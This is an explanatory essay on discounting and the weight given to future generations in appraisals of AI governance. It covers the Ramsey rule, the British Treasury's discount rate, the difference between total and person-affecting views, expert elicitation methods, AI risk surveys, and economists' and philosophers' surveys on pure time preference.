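# Who should set the weight on future generations in AI governance appraisal?

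## What a weight on future generations is

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that governments and companies use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Many of its measures impose costs now and may bring benefits only much later. A rule that makes developers test powerful models before release delays products this year, while the harm it might prevent could fall on people who are not yet born. To judge such a rule, a government has to decide how much the welfare of those later people counts against costs that people bear today. Economists usually express this weight as a single yearly rate, often below 1%. They have surveyed one another about this rate for climate policy and public investment, and one proposal is to do the same for AI policy by asking experts for the rate and using their answer in the analysis. Whether experts are the right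 people to ask depends largely on what kind of number it is.

### Appraisal and discounting

Before a government chooses between policies, its officials usually write an appraisal, a structured comparison of the costs and benefits of the options. British officials follow *The Green Book* (2013), a manual from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, which last updated it in October 2026. Departments must use it for proposals that involve significant public spending and should use it for regulations, so they would normally use it to appraise a British rule on AI.

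Costs and benefits fall in different years, so officials convert them to a common unit, present value, before adding them up. This is called discounting. The present value of a benefit that arrives in t years is the benefit divided by (1 + r)^t. Here r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which an appraisal reduces the value of future costs and benefits measured in money or consumption. At 3.5%, the standard British rate until October 2026, £100 of benefit thirty years away has a present value of about £36. At the same constant rate, £100 of benefit a hundred years away has a present value of about £3.20. These reductions don't reflect inflation, which officials remove before discounting.

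A reduction that steep can decide an appraisal by itself. But most of the 3.5% rate had nothing to do with the Treasury caring less about people a century away.

### The Ramsey rule

The usual way to take a discount rate apart goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation ought to save. His starting point was a sum of welfare over time. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, built a survey of economists around the modern version of that sum, which in yearly steps looks like this:

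W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1 + δ) + U(C₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

C is average consumption per person in each year, and U(C) is the welfare a person gets from it. δ (delta) is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare itself gets less weight because it comes later. If δ is zero, every year's welfare counts the same.

Welfare rises with consumption, but more and more slowly, so an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (eta), measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. At η = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much welfare from the extra pound, and at η = 2, a quarter as much. A high η therefore expresses a strong aversion to inequality.

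Now compare an extra pound today with an extra pound in year t. Today's pound adds a certain amount of welfare, C₀ to the power of −η. The later pound adds C_t to the power of −η, and the sum above then divides that by (1 + δ)^t. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, people in year t have (1 + g)^t times as much as people today. The later pound is then worth this fraction of today's:

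1 / [(1 + δ)^t × (1 + g)^(ηt)]

For rates of a few per cent, that is very nearly 1/(1 + δ + ηg)^t. So the value of later consumption falls each year by about δ + ηg, and this gives the Ramsey rule:

social discount rate = δ + ηg

Ramsey wanted to work out how much a nation should save. On his account, it saves enough when the return on its capital equals δ + ηg. Governments have since used δ + ηg as a formula for the discount rate.

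An example shows how the two terms differ. If growth is 2% a year and η = 1, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra pound will give them about 14% of the welfare it would give someone now. Economists call this reduction, the term ηg, the wealth effect. A δ of 0.5% then cuts the result to about 8%. The wealth effect accounts for most of the total reduction, and it would be the same for equally rich people alive today.

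Only δ is a weight on future people as such. The wealth effect depends on consumption, regardless of date. It vanishes if growth stops, and if later people are poorer than people today, g is negative and the same term values their consumption above ours. Governments apply the same reasoning among people who are alive at the same time. British appraisals give extra weight to benefits that go to poorer households, and they used an elasticity of 1.3 to do so until Freeman and Groom (2026) carried out a review for the Treasury. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* proposed using a single figure for both this weighting and the wealth effect. δ has no such parallel. It lowers the weight of a person's welfare in 2126 solely because of the year, whether that person is rich or destitute.

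The share of its full value that a future benefit keeps in today's calculation is its discount factor. For welfare, with δ as the only reason for discounting, the factor is 1/(1 + δ)^t:

| Years ahead | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5% | δ = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The rates of 0.5% and 1.1% are the median and mean of economists' answers to Drupp and colleagues. Over a ten-year policy, the two rates give similar weights. For a person living a century from now, the lower rate counts their welfare at three fifths of a present person's, and the higher rate at one third.

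### An official rate taken apart

Until October 2026 the British rate was a Ramsey rule with one addition. The formula in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) has the form

social discount rate = δ + L + ηg

The Treasury set pure time preference at 0.5%, the catastrophe component (L) at 1%, the elasticity at 1 and growth at 2%. It writes the elasticity as μ, where most economists write η. These values give a discount rate of 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%. The University of York (2026) reported that the government has since cut the headline rate to 3%, after Freeman and Groom's review.

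L covers unpredictable shocks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. L is mostly a forecast. If an earthquake destroys a reservoir in 2060, the reservoir will supply nobody in 2061, however much the government cares about the people alive then. The old British formula set L at 1%. Taken literally as the yearly chance of losing the benefits, this gives them a 37% chance of lasting a century. L therefore cut distant benefits more than the ethical term, δ, which was 0.5%. HM Treasury nevertheless added the two together and called the result "time preference", so someone who read only the total of 1.5% could not tell how much of it reflected a view about fairness between generations.

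The same guidance had two special rules that show the effect of δ. First, the Treasury discounted health effects and lives at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, because an extra year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. Removing the wealth effect raised δ's share of the rate from a seventh to a third. When the feared harm from AI is death or illness, δ therefore accounts for much more of the discounting than it does for a railway. Second, for proposals with a horizon beyond fifty years, officials had to repeat the calculation without δ and explain the difference. On the Treasury's schedule, which lets the rate fall in later decades, £1 of benefit a hundred years away was worth about 5 pence with δ and nearly 8 pence without it.

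### People who will exist anyway and people who may not

The phrase "weight on future generations" covers two decisions that have little to do with each other.

Suppose a government regulates the use of AI in hiring. The rule may change who gets which job in 2060 and how much they earn, but about as many people will be alive then either way. Almost any large policy changes which individuals are born, because it changes who meets whom, so "people who will exist anyway" is shorthand for a population of roughly the same size whatever the government does. The government has to decide how much the welfare of people alive in 2060 counts relative to ours, and δ represents that decision.

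Now suppose the government is considering a measure against an AI system that could kill everyone. If the catastrophe happens, there will be no people in 2160 to be worse off. To put a value on the measure, the government must decide whether to count the lives that people would have lived after the catastrophe as a loss, in addition to the deaths of everyone alive at the time. Philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. On a total view, a good life adds value to the world, so a future without people would be an enormous loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone, and nobody suffers from never having existed.

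No choice of δ settles that dispute. Suppose a population's size and welfare stay constant, and one year of its welfare counts as 1. On the total view, all future years together are worth 1/δ. That is 200 years of present welfare at δ = 0.5% and about 91 at δ = 1.1%, and it has no limit at δ = 0 unless some other hazard could end the population. On a strict person-affecting view, the people who would live only if the catastrophe is avoided add nothing at any of these rates. Two experts could therefore agree that generations count equally, both set δ at zero, and still disagree by an unlimited amount about the value of preventing extinction.

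The problem is hidden in the Ramsey framework because the framework works with averages. In *Choosing the Future*, a critical review of the field, Millner and Heal (2021) set population change aside and acknowledge that using consumption per head mostly commits them to a form of average utilitarianism, the view that what matters is people's average well-being. If the number of people in 2100 doubled at the same standard of living, W would not change. If there were no people, the formula would have no C for that year. Adding the same constant to U in every year also leaves the Ramsey rule unchanged, because the rule depends only on how much an *extra* pound adds to welfare. But that constant determines how good it is that people exist at all. Researchers could therefore study discounting for decades without having to choose it.

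That was reasonable for reservoirs and railways, but whether it is reasonable for AI policy depends on the policy. The climate surveys covered δ, so their results are relevant to AI rules that change how well later people live. For measures against extinction, they provide at most half of what an appraisal would need. The catastrophe component, L, also plays a different role for these measures. A measure that lowers the chance of disaster lowers L, so officials who leave L fixed in the discount rate will miss the benefit they are trying to value.

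### What people have argued about δ

The case for δ = 0 is that if two people differ only in their date of birth, the date seems a poor reason to count one of them for less. Freeman and Groom (2026) collect the classic statements in *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. Arthur Pigou, a founder of welfare economics, blamed a defective "telescopic faculty". Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel prize for his theory of growth, limited his claim to collective decisions. He held that people "in solemn conclave assembled" ought to act as if the rate were zero, which leaves individuals free to be as impatient as they like with their own lives. Nicholas Stern introduced the position into government with his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British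 Treasury. He concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a policy shifts wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. The British rule about repeating long calculations without δ came from him.

Others think a generation may favour its own. Kenneth Arrow, another Nobel laureate, quoted Rabbi Hillel: "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" On this view, people owe something to strangers in the far future but more to those closer to them, as parents owe more to their own children than to other people's. Arrow and others also argued that under strict impartiality (δ = 0), small gains to everyone who follows can outweigh almost any sacrifice today, even if those people are richer, because investment compounds and the line of later generations has no obvious end. Freeman and Groom give a more everyday example. In an economy without growth or risk, a planner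 with δ = 0 has no preference between a hospital now and the same hospital in 140 years, or in a thousand. Most people would build it now. At δ = 0.5%, however, one hospital now is worth about the same as two in 140 years, which is not obviously right either.

These are serious objections to unlimited impartial saving, but weaker arguments for a constant yearly δ. Partiality to those nearest to us might justify a high weight for our children and a lower one for everyone after, say, the fourth generation. A constant rate, however, keeps reducing the weight. At 0.5% a year, people 200 years away get about three fifths of the weight of people 100 years away, although both groups are complete strangers to us. δ also doesn't distinguish between a present generation that is overburdened and one that is merely reluctant. Some philosophers would therefore keep δ at zero and check separately whether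 a policy overburdens people now. Freeman and Groom doubt that governments would run such a check reliably, and see a small positive δ as a rough safeguard.

William Nordhaus, the American economist behind the climate model DICE, instead wanted the discount rate to match how people save and invest. He compared himself to a marine biologist, who can study what sea creatures eat without approving of it. If ordinary investments return 4% a year and a public project returns 2%, the government could leave later people more by investing the money elsewhere, provided someone hands on the proceeds. The modeller chooses η and g, then sets δ so that the model matches observed returns. The 2023 version of DICE has a δ of 1% and an elasticity of 1.5.

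The market approach is attractive because no planner imposes private moral views on everyone else. Millner and Heal present it at its strongest, but they doubt it partly because people who are not yet born cannot trade. The longest government bonds also typically run for thirty years, so there is hardly any market price for a safe benefit a century away. They also object to the common label "positive", meaning purely factual, because using market prices to value the future requires an ethical judgment. Freeman and Groom warn that a δ calculated as a remainder absorbs every other error in the model, such as a wrong growth forecast or a tax that the modeller ignored. They would use market rates as a check on an ethical choice, which seems to be about as much as the evidence supports.

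According to Drupp and colleagues, Stern's central discount rate was 1.4% and Nordhaus's long-run rate was 4.5%. Avoiding £100 of climate damage a century from now justifies spending about £25 today at Stern's rate, but a little over £1 at Nordhaus's. Only part of this gap comes from δ, because Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about the wealth effect. But their dispute made it clear to economists that a moral parameter, a number that expresses a value judgment rather than a fact, could decide the result of a technical study.

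### Who might choose the number

Forecasters can estimate growth and the chance of catastrophe. The elasticity is partly a fact about how people's wellbeing changes with income and partly a judgment about inequality. Of the parameters, δ is the most purely a moral judgment, and four kinds of people have some claim to set it.

Domain experts are specialists in the subject under appraisal or in the method of appraisal. For an AI policy, these could be machine-learning researchers or economists who work on discounting. An economist can say how raising δ from 0.5% to 1.1% changes the value of a benefit in 2126. A machine-learning researcher may never have encountered δ, but may be better able to judge whether there is a catastrophe to avoid. Drupp and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Robert Pindyck for the view that questions this complicated call for "genuine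 specialists". Moral philosophers have a different kind of claim, because they have spent careers on the hardest parts of the problem, equal treatment and people who may never exist. Few of them, though, have had to choose a number that an appraisal can use.

The public pays for the policies, and the future people they affect will be its descendants. The economist Partha Dasgupta, among others, has argued for setting the discount rate more democratically. But citizens rarely think in terms of yearly discount rates over centuries, and how a survey asks the question can change their answers.

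Elected governments have the authority to set the weight and can lose office over their decisions, but only present voters can remove them. In practice they tend to rely on specialists. HM Treasury's *Review of discounting in the Green Book* (2025), the latest the British government has commissioned, gave two economists full authority over the content of their report, while the Treasury kept the discretion to accept or reject their recommendations.

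## How experts are asked, and what AI experts have been asked so far

The two economists who reviewed the British rate gave the Treasury advice. Expert elicitation is a more formal way to get numerical judgments from experts, with rules about whom to ask, how to ask them and what to do with the answers. Governments mostly use it when they have to act and nobody has measured what they need to know. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, describe a Dutch example. Researchers wanted to model how Campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, spreads during chicken processing. They had no experimental data, so they interviewed twelve experts one at a time, at a total cost of roughly 50,000 euros, and derived the model's parameters from the answers.

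Most of this procedure would carry over to δ. The exception is the step that separates good answers from bad ones.

### The procedure, step by step

The organisers first define the quantity to be estimated. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2013) requires a question that passes the "Clairvoyance Test": a person who could see the entire future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" fails this test, while "Will the British unemployment rate exceed 10% in any month before 2035?" comes close to passing. Knol and colleagues report that even a slight rephrasing can change numerical answers by 4 to 15%.

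Then they choose a panel, which is usually small. The practitioners whom Knol and colleagues cite want at least six experts and see little benefit in more than twelve. For a panel on the health effects of very fine airborne particles, the organisers searched the literature for people who had written at least two papers on the subject, asked them to nominate colleagues, and invited those with the most nominations. However, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations correlate with the quality of people's judgments about uncertain facts. They recommend choosing a varied panel instead.

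The experts first answer alone, so that a dominant colleague can't sway them. Organisers often ask for a best estimate, upper and lower bounds, and written reasons. If a parameter is too abstract to judge directly, they can ask about something more familiar and calculate the parameter from the replies, as the Campylobacter researchers did. They can also ask the same question in two ways. In a study of genetically modified crops, experts rated sources of uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, then divided poker chips among them according to how much they would pay to remove each source. The two rankings often differed when they should have matched.

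Many organisers then share the answers with the experts. In the Delphi method, they show an anonymous panel how everyone answered and why, let people revise their answers, and repeat this for two or more rounds. According to Hanea and colleagues, experts tend to stay close to their first answer and move only when they hear good reasons, and discussion usually improves the group's judgment. At the end, the organisers report the spread of answers, usually with one combined figure. If the panel contains rival schools of thought, a decision-maker may learn more from seeing each school's answers separately.

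### The missing check

Forecasts about AI can be checked against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. A common scoring method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, the 81% forecast will score 0.04 and the 30% forecast 0.49. If it doesn't, they will score 0.66 and 0.09. A forecaster's skill is hard to judge from one question, so a useful record needs a few dozen.

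When outcomes will come too late, organisers add calibration questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and can then give more weight to the experts who answer them well. Hanea and colleagues cite an analysis of 322 experts in 63 studies and conclude that performance-based weights usually give better combined answers than equal weights. They also think validation is "nearly impossible" without calibration questions.

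Suppose a panel supplies both g, the growth rate, and δ. By 2036 statisticians will have measured ten years of growth, and the organisers can check whose estimates of g were close. But no measurement in 2036 or 2126 will show that δ should have been 0.5% rather than 1.1%. Even the clairvoyant, who could describe every life in 2126 in detail, would still have to decide how much those lives count today.

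Hanea and colleagues advise that calibration questions must require the same kind of thinking as the real question, because they see no reason to expect that skill at one type of task transfers to another. On this view, the economists with the best growth forecasts should not be trusted on δ because of that record.

A Delphi panel's agreement on a value of δ is also harder to interpret than agreement on a growth forecast, because there is no eventual outcome to show whether the panel was wrong. Its members may have heard a good argument or simply drifted towards the majority, and the organisers have little beyond the written reasons from which to judge which happened.

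Specialists in elicitation mostly respond by excluding questions of value. The EPA limits elicitation to the state of knowledge and leaves values and preferences to appointed or elected decision-makers. Hanea and colleagues reserve structured protocols for questions that are "hypothetically verifiable". Health researchers, however, add different illnesses together using disability weights, which express how severe a disease is. Knol and colleagues note that these weights rest on expert judgment by definition, and whether a year with one disease is worse than a year with another is at least partly a question of value. This is a precedent for putting experts' value judgments into official calculations, but no later observation can settle whether those judgments are right.

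Organisers can still check whether an expert understood the question, whether the expert gives the same δ for two versions of it, and whether their reasons stand up to criticism. These weaker checks detect confusion, but two clear-headed experts can pass all of them and give different values of δ.

### What AI researchers have asked their panels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent Delphi study of AI risk, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, and rated only those they knew about. For each risk they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least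 a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%.

These numbers are forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues caution that their panelists are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate prediction. They didn't ask the panel for a weight on future people, which would have made little difference over five years. At a δ of 0.5%, welfare five years away keeps 98% of its full value, and at 1.1% it keeps 95%.

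Their scale contained value judgments that the organisers had made beforehand. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The American value of a statistical life, which the government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, is about $10 million. At that value, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. Catastrophic is also the highest category on the scale, so it includes both the death of a million people and the extinction of humanity. An expert who thinks extinction is far worse, because of all the generations that would never be born, cannot record that view.

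The panel did answer one set of moral questions, about who is responsible for dealing with each risk. Saeri and colleagues regard the disagreement on these questions as largely normative. More data wouldn't settle whether a company that supplies computing power should be responsible for harms further down the supply chain. AI experts are evidently willing to answer moral questions like these in a Delphi study.

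In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a variant better suited to values, the Policy Delphi, in which organisers try to map disagreement rather than reduce it. They invited 203 specialists in European AI policy in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Respondents rated statements about future policy, such as whether the EU will set up citizen panels on AI, separately for likelihood and desirability. They considered greater citizen participation desirable but less probable. A survey on δ would also need to separate what respondents expect from what they think is right. The topics that Ojanen and colleagues list include the risks of AI, gaps in EU law, global cooperation and industrial policy, but not a weight on later generations.

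Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) came closer to the subject of future welfare. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people about digital minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that such minds will exist at 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Median answers also implied that within five years of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Respondents reached no consensus on whether that welfare would be positive overall. They also judged whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good. These questions cover how much welfare the future may hold and what to do about it, but not how much that welfare should count today.

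In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults how confident a person would need to be that an AI system has subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). The median answer was 65% among researchers and 67% among the public, with a very wide spread in both groups. This threshold is the closest thing to a moral parameter in these surveys, and hundreds of AI researchers put a number on it even though no fact determines it.

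Other surveys do not measure the weight experts put on future generations. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports the views of 120 AI experts and 400 American voters on the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, and deliberately does not separate short-term risks from longer-term ones. An older survey, which its organiser describes in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, went to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it is that too little technical safety research will leave the "overall value of the future" drastically lower than it could have been. To answer, each person needs some idea of what makes a future valuable, including whether unborn lives count. But the reply is a probability, and nobody can extract the value judgment from it.

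None of the questions these researchers describe asks for a weight on future people, and a search found no study in which AI governance experts were asked for δ, the rate of pure time preference. The model for such a study would have to come from economics, where Drupp and colleagues asked for δ as a separate number.

### Who gets onto the panel

Somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert, and for a moral parameter that decision can amount to choosing the answer. Suppose a panel of 100 people is split between those who favour an annual discount rate of 0% and those who favour 1%, and the organisers report the median, or middle answer. The median is 1% if 49 people favour 0%, and 0% if 51 do. If the panel is split equally, the usual convention gives 0.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. Replacing two people can therefore raise the weight on welfare in 100 years from 37% to 100%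 of its full value. The same change would lower the mean only from 0.51% to 0.49%, so the rule for combining answers matters too. A real panel would include people with views in between, who would soften the jump, but its composition would still affect the result.

Current AI surveys differ in whom they count as an expert. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. It invites people who have published at particular venues, which its *FAQ* says increased from two to six in 2023, so its panel consists of machine-learning researchers. Saeri and colleagues required either two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Those conditions make sense for ranking AI risks, but for setting δ they would admit an adviser who has never thought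 about discounting and exclude an economist who has spent thirty years on it but never written about AI. Caviola and Saad's panel was more mixed, with 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise.

Survey results depend on who accepts an invitation as well as who receives one. Saeri and colleagues sent direct invitations to 826 people, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272 respondents presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer may be more worried about AI than their peers. In the European panel, only two of the 22 first-round respondents came from industry. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably over-represents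 people who consider digital minds plausible or important.

Some evidence suggests that such differences affect the answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Knowing the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek out the arguments. Either way, an organiser who recruits at safety conferences will get different forecasts from one who recruits at machine-learning conferences. The finding concerns risk, and nobody has tested whether the same holds for δ.

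Technical and philosophical writers have also disagreed about whether experts should have this kind of authority at all. One discourse analysis covered 81 academic articles and books on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as intelligent as humans. Of these, 38 were technical, 39 came from philosophy and neighbouring fields, and four belonged to both groups. Writers in both groups agreed that people have moral obligations to future generations. But technical writers tended to favour giving technical experts more power, partly because they expected elected politicians to be short-sighted and ill-informed about technology. Philosophical writers preferred wider public participation, and some doubted that anyone can be an expert on a machine that nobody has built. The analysis is weak evidence about AI experts today, because it predates the current AI boom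 and depends on one researcher's reading of the texts. Still, it suggests that a technical panel might be more willing than a philosophical one to set δ.

Opinion pollsters avoid this problem by matching their sample to the national population. Organisers of an expert survey on δ have no such population to match, so they cannot look up what share of "the experts" should be philosophers. They can at least fix the shares before sending invitations, and publish each group's answers separately so that readers can see how a different mix would have changed the result.

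### What a usable questionnaire would ask

Few AI researchers think in yearly rates of pure time preference, so a survey would do better to begin with a choice between two policies that cost the same. One gives a year of healthy life to a person alive now, and the other gives it to people alive in 2126. Everyone is equally well off and certain to exist. The survey then asks how many healthy years in 2126 would be as valuable as one today. If the answer is N, the yearly rate, δ, is N^(1/100) − 1. An answer of 1 means a δ of zero, 2 means about 0.7%, and 10 means about 2.3%. The organisers can then ask for the yearly rate directly and compare the two answers. Someone who says "1%" but treats one year now as equal to 1.2 years in 2126 has misunderstood something, since a rate of 1% implies 2.7 years.

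Organisers should pose the same choice over at least two time horizons. Suppose a respondent thinks that one healthy year now is worth two in 2046, and also two in 2126. The first answer implies a δ of about 3.5% and the second about 0.7%. The answers can still be consistent, because someone who favours the living over all later generations, but treats those later generations alike, would give both. No constant δ can express that view, and a questionnaire with a single horizon would not reveal it. The organisers should also state how far ahead the appraisal will look, because an expert may give one answer for fifty years and another for five hundred.

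A survey should ask separately about people who may never exist, because δ doesn't cover them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, stress risks that could prevent future generations from being born, and that many regard AI as the leading source of such risk this century. To isolate the issue, the survey could describe an artificial case in which everyone now alive lives a full and contented life but nobody is born after them, then ask whether the absence of later generations is a loss in itself. Respondents could answer with a number from 0, if it is no loss, to 1, if a good life that never begins counts as much as one that somebody actually lives. A strict person-affecting view implies 0 and a total view implies 1.

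An expert's answer about δ may also include the risk of extinction. An expert who thinks all generations count equally, but believes there is a 1% chance each year that humanity will end, might give 1% as her discount rate on welfare. A colleague who expects humanity to survive but cares less about later people might give the same answer. If officials take her 1% as δ and add their own catastrophe component of 1%, they count the danger twice, and welfare a century away keeps about 14% of its value instead of 37%. The questionnaire should therefore tell respondents to assume that humanity survives when they answer about δ. It should ask about extinction risk in a separate question, which forecasters with a track record can answer. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Spread evenly over the years,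 that is about 0.04% a year, far below the 1% that the old British formula included for catastrophes and other shocks.

A survey also needs to define "people". If digital minds count, there may be far more welfare in the future than we would estimate from a forecast of the human population. Saeri and colleagues had this problem when they asked experts to rate harm to AI systems on a scale designed for harm to humans. The experts didn't know how to apply the scale, and their ratings were so hard to interpret that the researchers left them out of the main charts. A survey could ask about humans first and then repeat the question with digital minds included.

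Some respondents will reject the exercise. In the AGI literature, both technical and philosophical writers criticised utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare. δ comes from a sum of welfare over time, so a person who thinks about the future in terms of rights or duties may have no δ to report. If the form requires a number, such a person will probably enter zero or a guess. An option to decline, with space for a reason, would keep those answers out of the median.

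For all these reasons, the questions need a trial run. Saeri and colleagues tested their scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in, and changed the thresholds as a result. The organisers could test the question about δ in the same way to find out what a respondent means by "1%", since the respondent may be thinking of economic growth rather than δ.

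## How far economists and philosophers agree

Economists have answered questions like these for a quarter of a century, though about climate change and public investment rather than AI. In 2014 many of them settled on a discount rate of about 2%, and a small group of philosophers later gave much the same figure. But experts can agree by recommending the same rate, finding the same rate acceptable, supporting the same policy or sharing the same reasons. The surveys found considerable agreement on rates, but much less on δ and on the reasons behind it. An AI appraisal that involves lives depends heavily on δ, so a consensus on 2% helps it less than one might expect.

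### What economists answered

In 2001 the economist Martin Weitzman published a survey that asked more than 2,000 economists what interest rate, after inflation, should be used to discount projects to counter climate change. Drupp and colleagues report that the answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3% and a mean of about 4%. A benefit of £100 a century from now is worth about £2,100 today at −3%, and less than a millionth of a penny at 27%. Weitzman asked only for an overall rate, so nobody could tell whether an economist who answered 6% expected rapid growth, followed market interest rates or cared little about later people.

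Drupp and colleagues designed their own survey to separate these possibilities. They searched 103 leading economics journals for work on social discounting published since 2000 and found 627 authors they could contact. Between May and November 2014 they received 197 usable replies, of which 185 gave numbers and 12 gave only comments.

The questionnaire told respondents to imagine that an international governmental organisation wanted their advice on public projects with effects across generations. It needed single numbers, averaged over the whole world and over more than 100 years. The projects' benefits were to be "certainty-equivalent", meaning that each risky benefit had already been replaced with a sure sum of equal value. Respondents gave a growth rate, δ, η and a risk-free interest rate. They divided 100% between two grounds for choosing a discount rate, justice towards future generations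 and the expected returns on financial assets. They then recommended a discount rate, along with the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

This wording mentions neither climate change nor AI, so in principle the answers apply to any policy with very long effects, but some respondents had climate change in mind. One economist wrote that questions of justice were critical for climate change but not so important for a bridge. It is not known whether that economist would have considered an AI rule more like climate change or more like a bridge.

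The median recommended discount rate was 2%, which was also the most common answer. The mean was 2.3%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%, a much narrower spread than Weitzman found. Drupp and colleagues suggest that newer economists favour lower rates, that the debate after the Stern review changed some older economists' minds, and that specialists may differ from economists in general.

The answers on δ were more divided. The most common was zero, and 38% of respondents gave a figure between 0% and 0.1%. But the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest answer 8%. At 8%, welfare a century from now gets about 1/2,200 of the weight of welfare today. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, had reported "a broad consensus" among experts for a δ of zero or close to it, but Drupp and colleagues could not confirm this.

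The median of 0.5% may also depend on who replied. The 58 economists who answered the first email had a median δ of 0.38%. Those who needed a reminder had a median of 0.9%, and a dozen who replied only after the researchers followed up with them individually had a median of 1%. Welfare a century away gets 68% of the weight of present welfare at a δ of 0.38%, and 41% at 0.9%. Drupp and colleagues found no such pattern in the recommended discount rates, and the difference in δ was no longer statistically significant when they split the respondents into equal halves. Still, if the pattern is real, the 430 or so economists who gave no usable answer might have favoured a higher δ than those who did.

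The sample was also unrepresentative of the world's population. Of the respondents whose details the researchers could find, 167 were men and 16 were women, and only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Economists in Europe recommended an average discount rate of 1.9%, and those elsewhere 2.6%.

### Rates that economists could accept

Much of the case for a consensus rests on the ranges of rates the economists found acceptable rather than the single rates they recommended. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, more than any other rate. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%. The ranges are useful to a government because it needs a rate that most advisers can accept more than one they would all have chosen.

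Drupp and colleagues also report that 92% were comfortable with a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%. This figure includes everyone whose acceptable range overlaps that interval, even if they have no acceptable rate in common. For example, it would count both an economist who accepts anything from 0% to 1.5% and one who accepts anything from 2.5% to 8%. When they had to name one rate, 68% chose a figure between 1% and 3%.

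The survey did not collect a similar range of acceptable values for δ, and nobody else has measured one. An economist who answered zero might have accepted 0.5% for the sake of agreement or considered any positive value indefensible.

### What philosophers answered

Most official advice on discounting has come from economists, who have no special training in ethics. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, therefore put the same questions to philosophers. They found 46 whose publications showed expertise on discounting, and 29 replied between October 2016 and April 2017. Only 15 gave any numbers, and each question received 10 to 14 numerical answers. A further search in 2019 found ten more candidates, none of whom took part.

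| | Economists: median | Economists: mean | Philosophers: median | Philosophers: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended discount rate | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Growth rate (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Weight on justice, as against market returns | 70% | 62% | 80% | 79% |

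The two groups' recommended rates look almost identical, and ten of the eleven philosophers who gave an acceptable range included 2% in it. Nesje and colleagues describe this as "strong agreement". They compared the groups with a rank-sum test, which ranks all 192 recommended rates and checks whether the philosophers' answers cluster towards one end. The p-value was 0.818, which means that if both groups' answers came from the same distribution, a difference at least this large would occur about 82% of the time.

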